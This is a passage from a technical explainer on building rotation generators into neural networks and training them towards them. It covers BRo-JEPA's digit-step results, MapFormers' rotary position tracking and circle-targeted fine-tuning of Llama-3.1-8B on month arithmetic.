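The rest of BRo-JEPA takes another approach, building the generator into a network before training it. The network receives an image of a handwritten digit and an instruction such as "+3". An encoder turns the image into a vector of 64 coordinates, or 32 planes, and the instruction "+k" rotates plane i by kθᵢ. Training brings the rotated vector close to the encoder's vector for an image of the correct digit. Jha and colleagues trained with only +1 and −1 and tested on all steps from ±2 to ±9. The table gives the accuracy of four versions with the same type of encoder.

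| Version | Steps of ±1 | Unseen steps | Unseen steps, by repeating ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without rotations | 97.93% | 1.27% | not applicable |
| Vector prediction, free network in place of rotations | 99.32% | 3.48% | 99.32% |
| Classifier with rotations at fixed angles | 99.35% | 53.62% | not applicable |
| BRo-JEPA with learned angles | 99.44% | 99.44% | 99.44% |

The right rotations are not enough, since the classifier that uses them gets barely half the unseen steps right. The difference is due to the training target. Let z₃ be the vector of a 3. BRo-JEPA's training requires R(θ)z₃ ≈ z₄ and R(θ)z₄ ≈ z₅, which together imply R(2θ)z₃ ≈ z₅ without any example of "+2". The classifier only has to label R(θ)z₃ as a 4. The rotated vector need not be near z₄, so the training does not determine the result of a second rotation.

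The free network performs "+1" so accurately that eight or nine repetitions still give the right digit, but it fails when given "+3" as a single instruction. A network can therefore pass a composition test of repeated steps without containing a rotation or any general rule for steps of other sizes.

Rotations with one shared angle are less reliable because training can settle on an unsuitable angle. If it settles on 72° instead of 36°, digits five apart land on the same point. Using several angles avoids this, and the advantage grows with the size of the cycle. On the 26 letters of the alphabet, the version with many learned angles got 94.35% of the unseen steps right, compared with 51.27% for the version with one. Jha and colleagues present the design as suitable for tasks whose cyclic structure is known beforehand.

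Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, built generators into transformers for tasks that require tracking a position. In one task, the input alternates between movements on a grid and the objects found there, and the network has to predict the object when it returns to a place. The input does not mark which tokens are movements. The network computes a duration Δ from each token and turns each 2×2 block by ωΔ, where ω is a learned speed. The blocks should turn for movements but not for objects.

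Rotations in the same plane commute, so the network can add up all the durations and apply a single rotation at the end:

exp(ωΔ₁J) exp(ωΔ₂J) … exp(ωΔₙJ) = exp(ω(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)J).

The path "up, right, right, down" then correctly ends at the same position as "right, right". If Δ is the same for every token, the network reduces to ordinary rotary encoding. Rambaud and colleagues report nearly perfect results on sequences unlike those in training, where standard transformers fail, and some improvement on natural language. If the order of movements matters, the network needs several generators that do not commute, and it has to multiply the matrices one by one.

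Both designs show that networks can learn useful angles and encodings when given a rotation block. They don't show that a language model without one learns a rotation, and the free network in the table above did not learn one.

### Training towards ideal circles

Researchers can also use the geometry as a training signal without changing the architecture. Todd and colleagues did this in the calendar experiment described earlier and raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. For each value v of the starting month or the number of months to add, the target in a plane of period T was the point at the angle 360° × v/T on a circle. One part of the loss pulled the average activation for each value towards its target, and the other controlled how widely individual prompts scattered around that average.

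Ordinary training on the answers moved the model in the same direction and also made the decimal circles for the total more regular. Across the two kinds of training, the fit to ideal circles (R²) rose by an average of 0.23 for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. The result from training on answers is better evidence that the circles matter for the task than the gain from geometric training alone, because the answers contained no information about circles. But the circles alone did not account for the improvement, since copying them into the original model helped no more than copying a random subspace of the same size.

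This experiment uses one target position for each value, and its loss never applies a step from one value to the next. The experiment therefore tests a Fourier description but does not distinguish it from a description by a generator. A loss based on a generator G would penalise the distance between G h(a) and h(a + 1) for individual activations h, wherever they lie. Training with this loss on a few step sizes and testing on others would show whether the rule for the step helps the model more than the list of target positions does.
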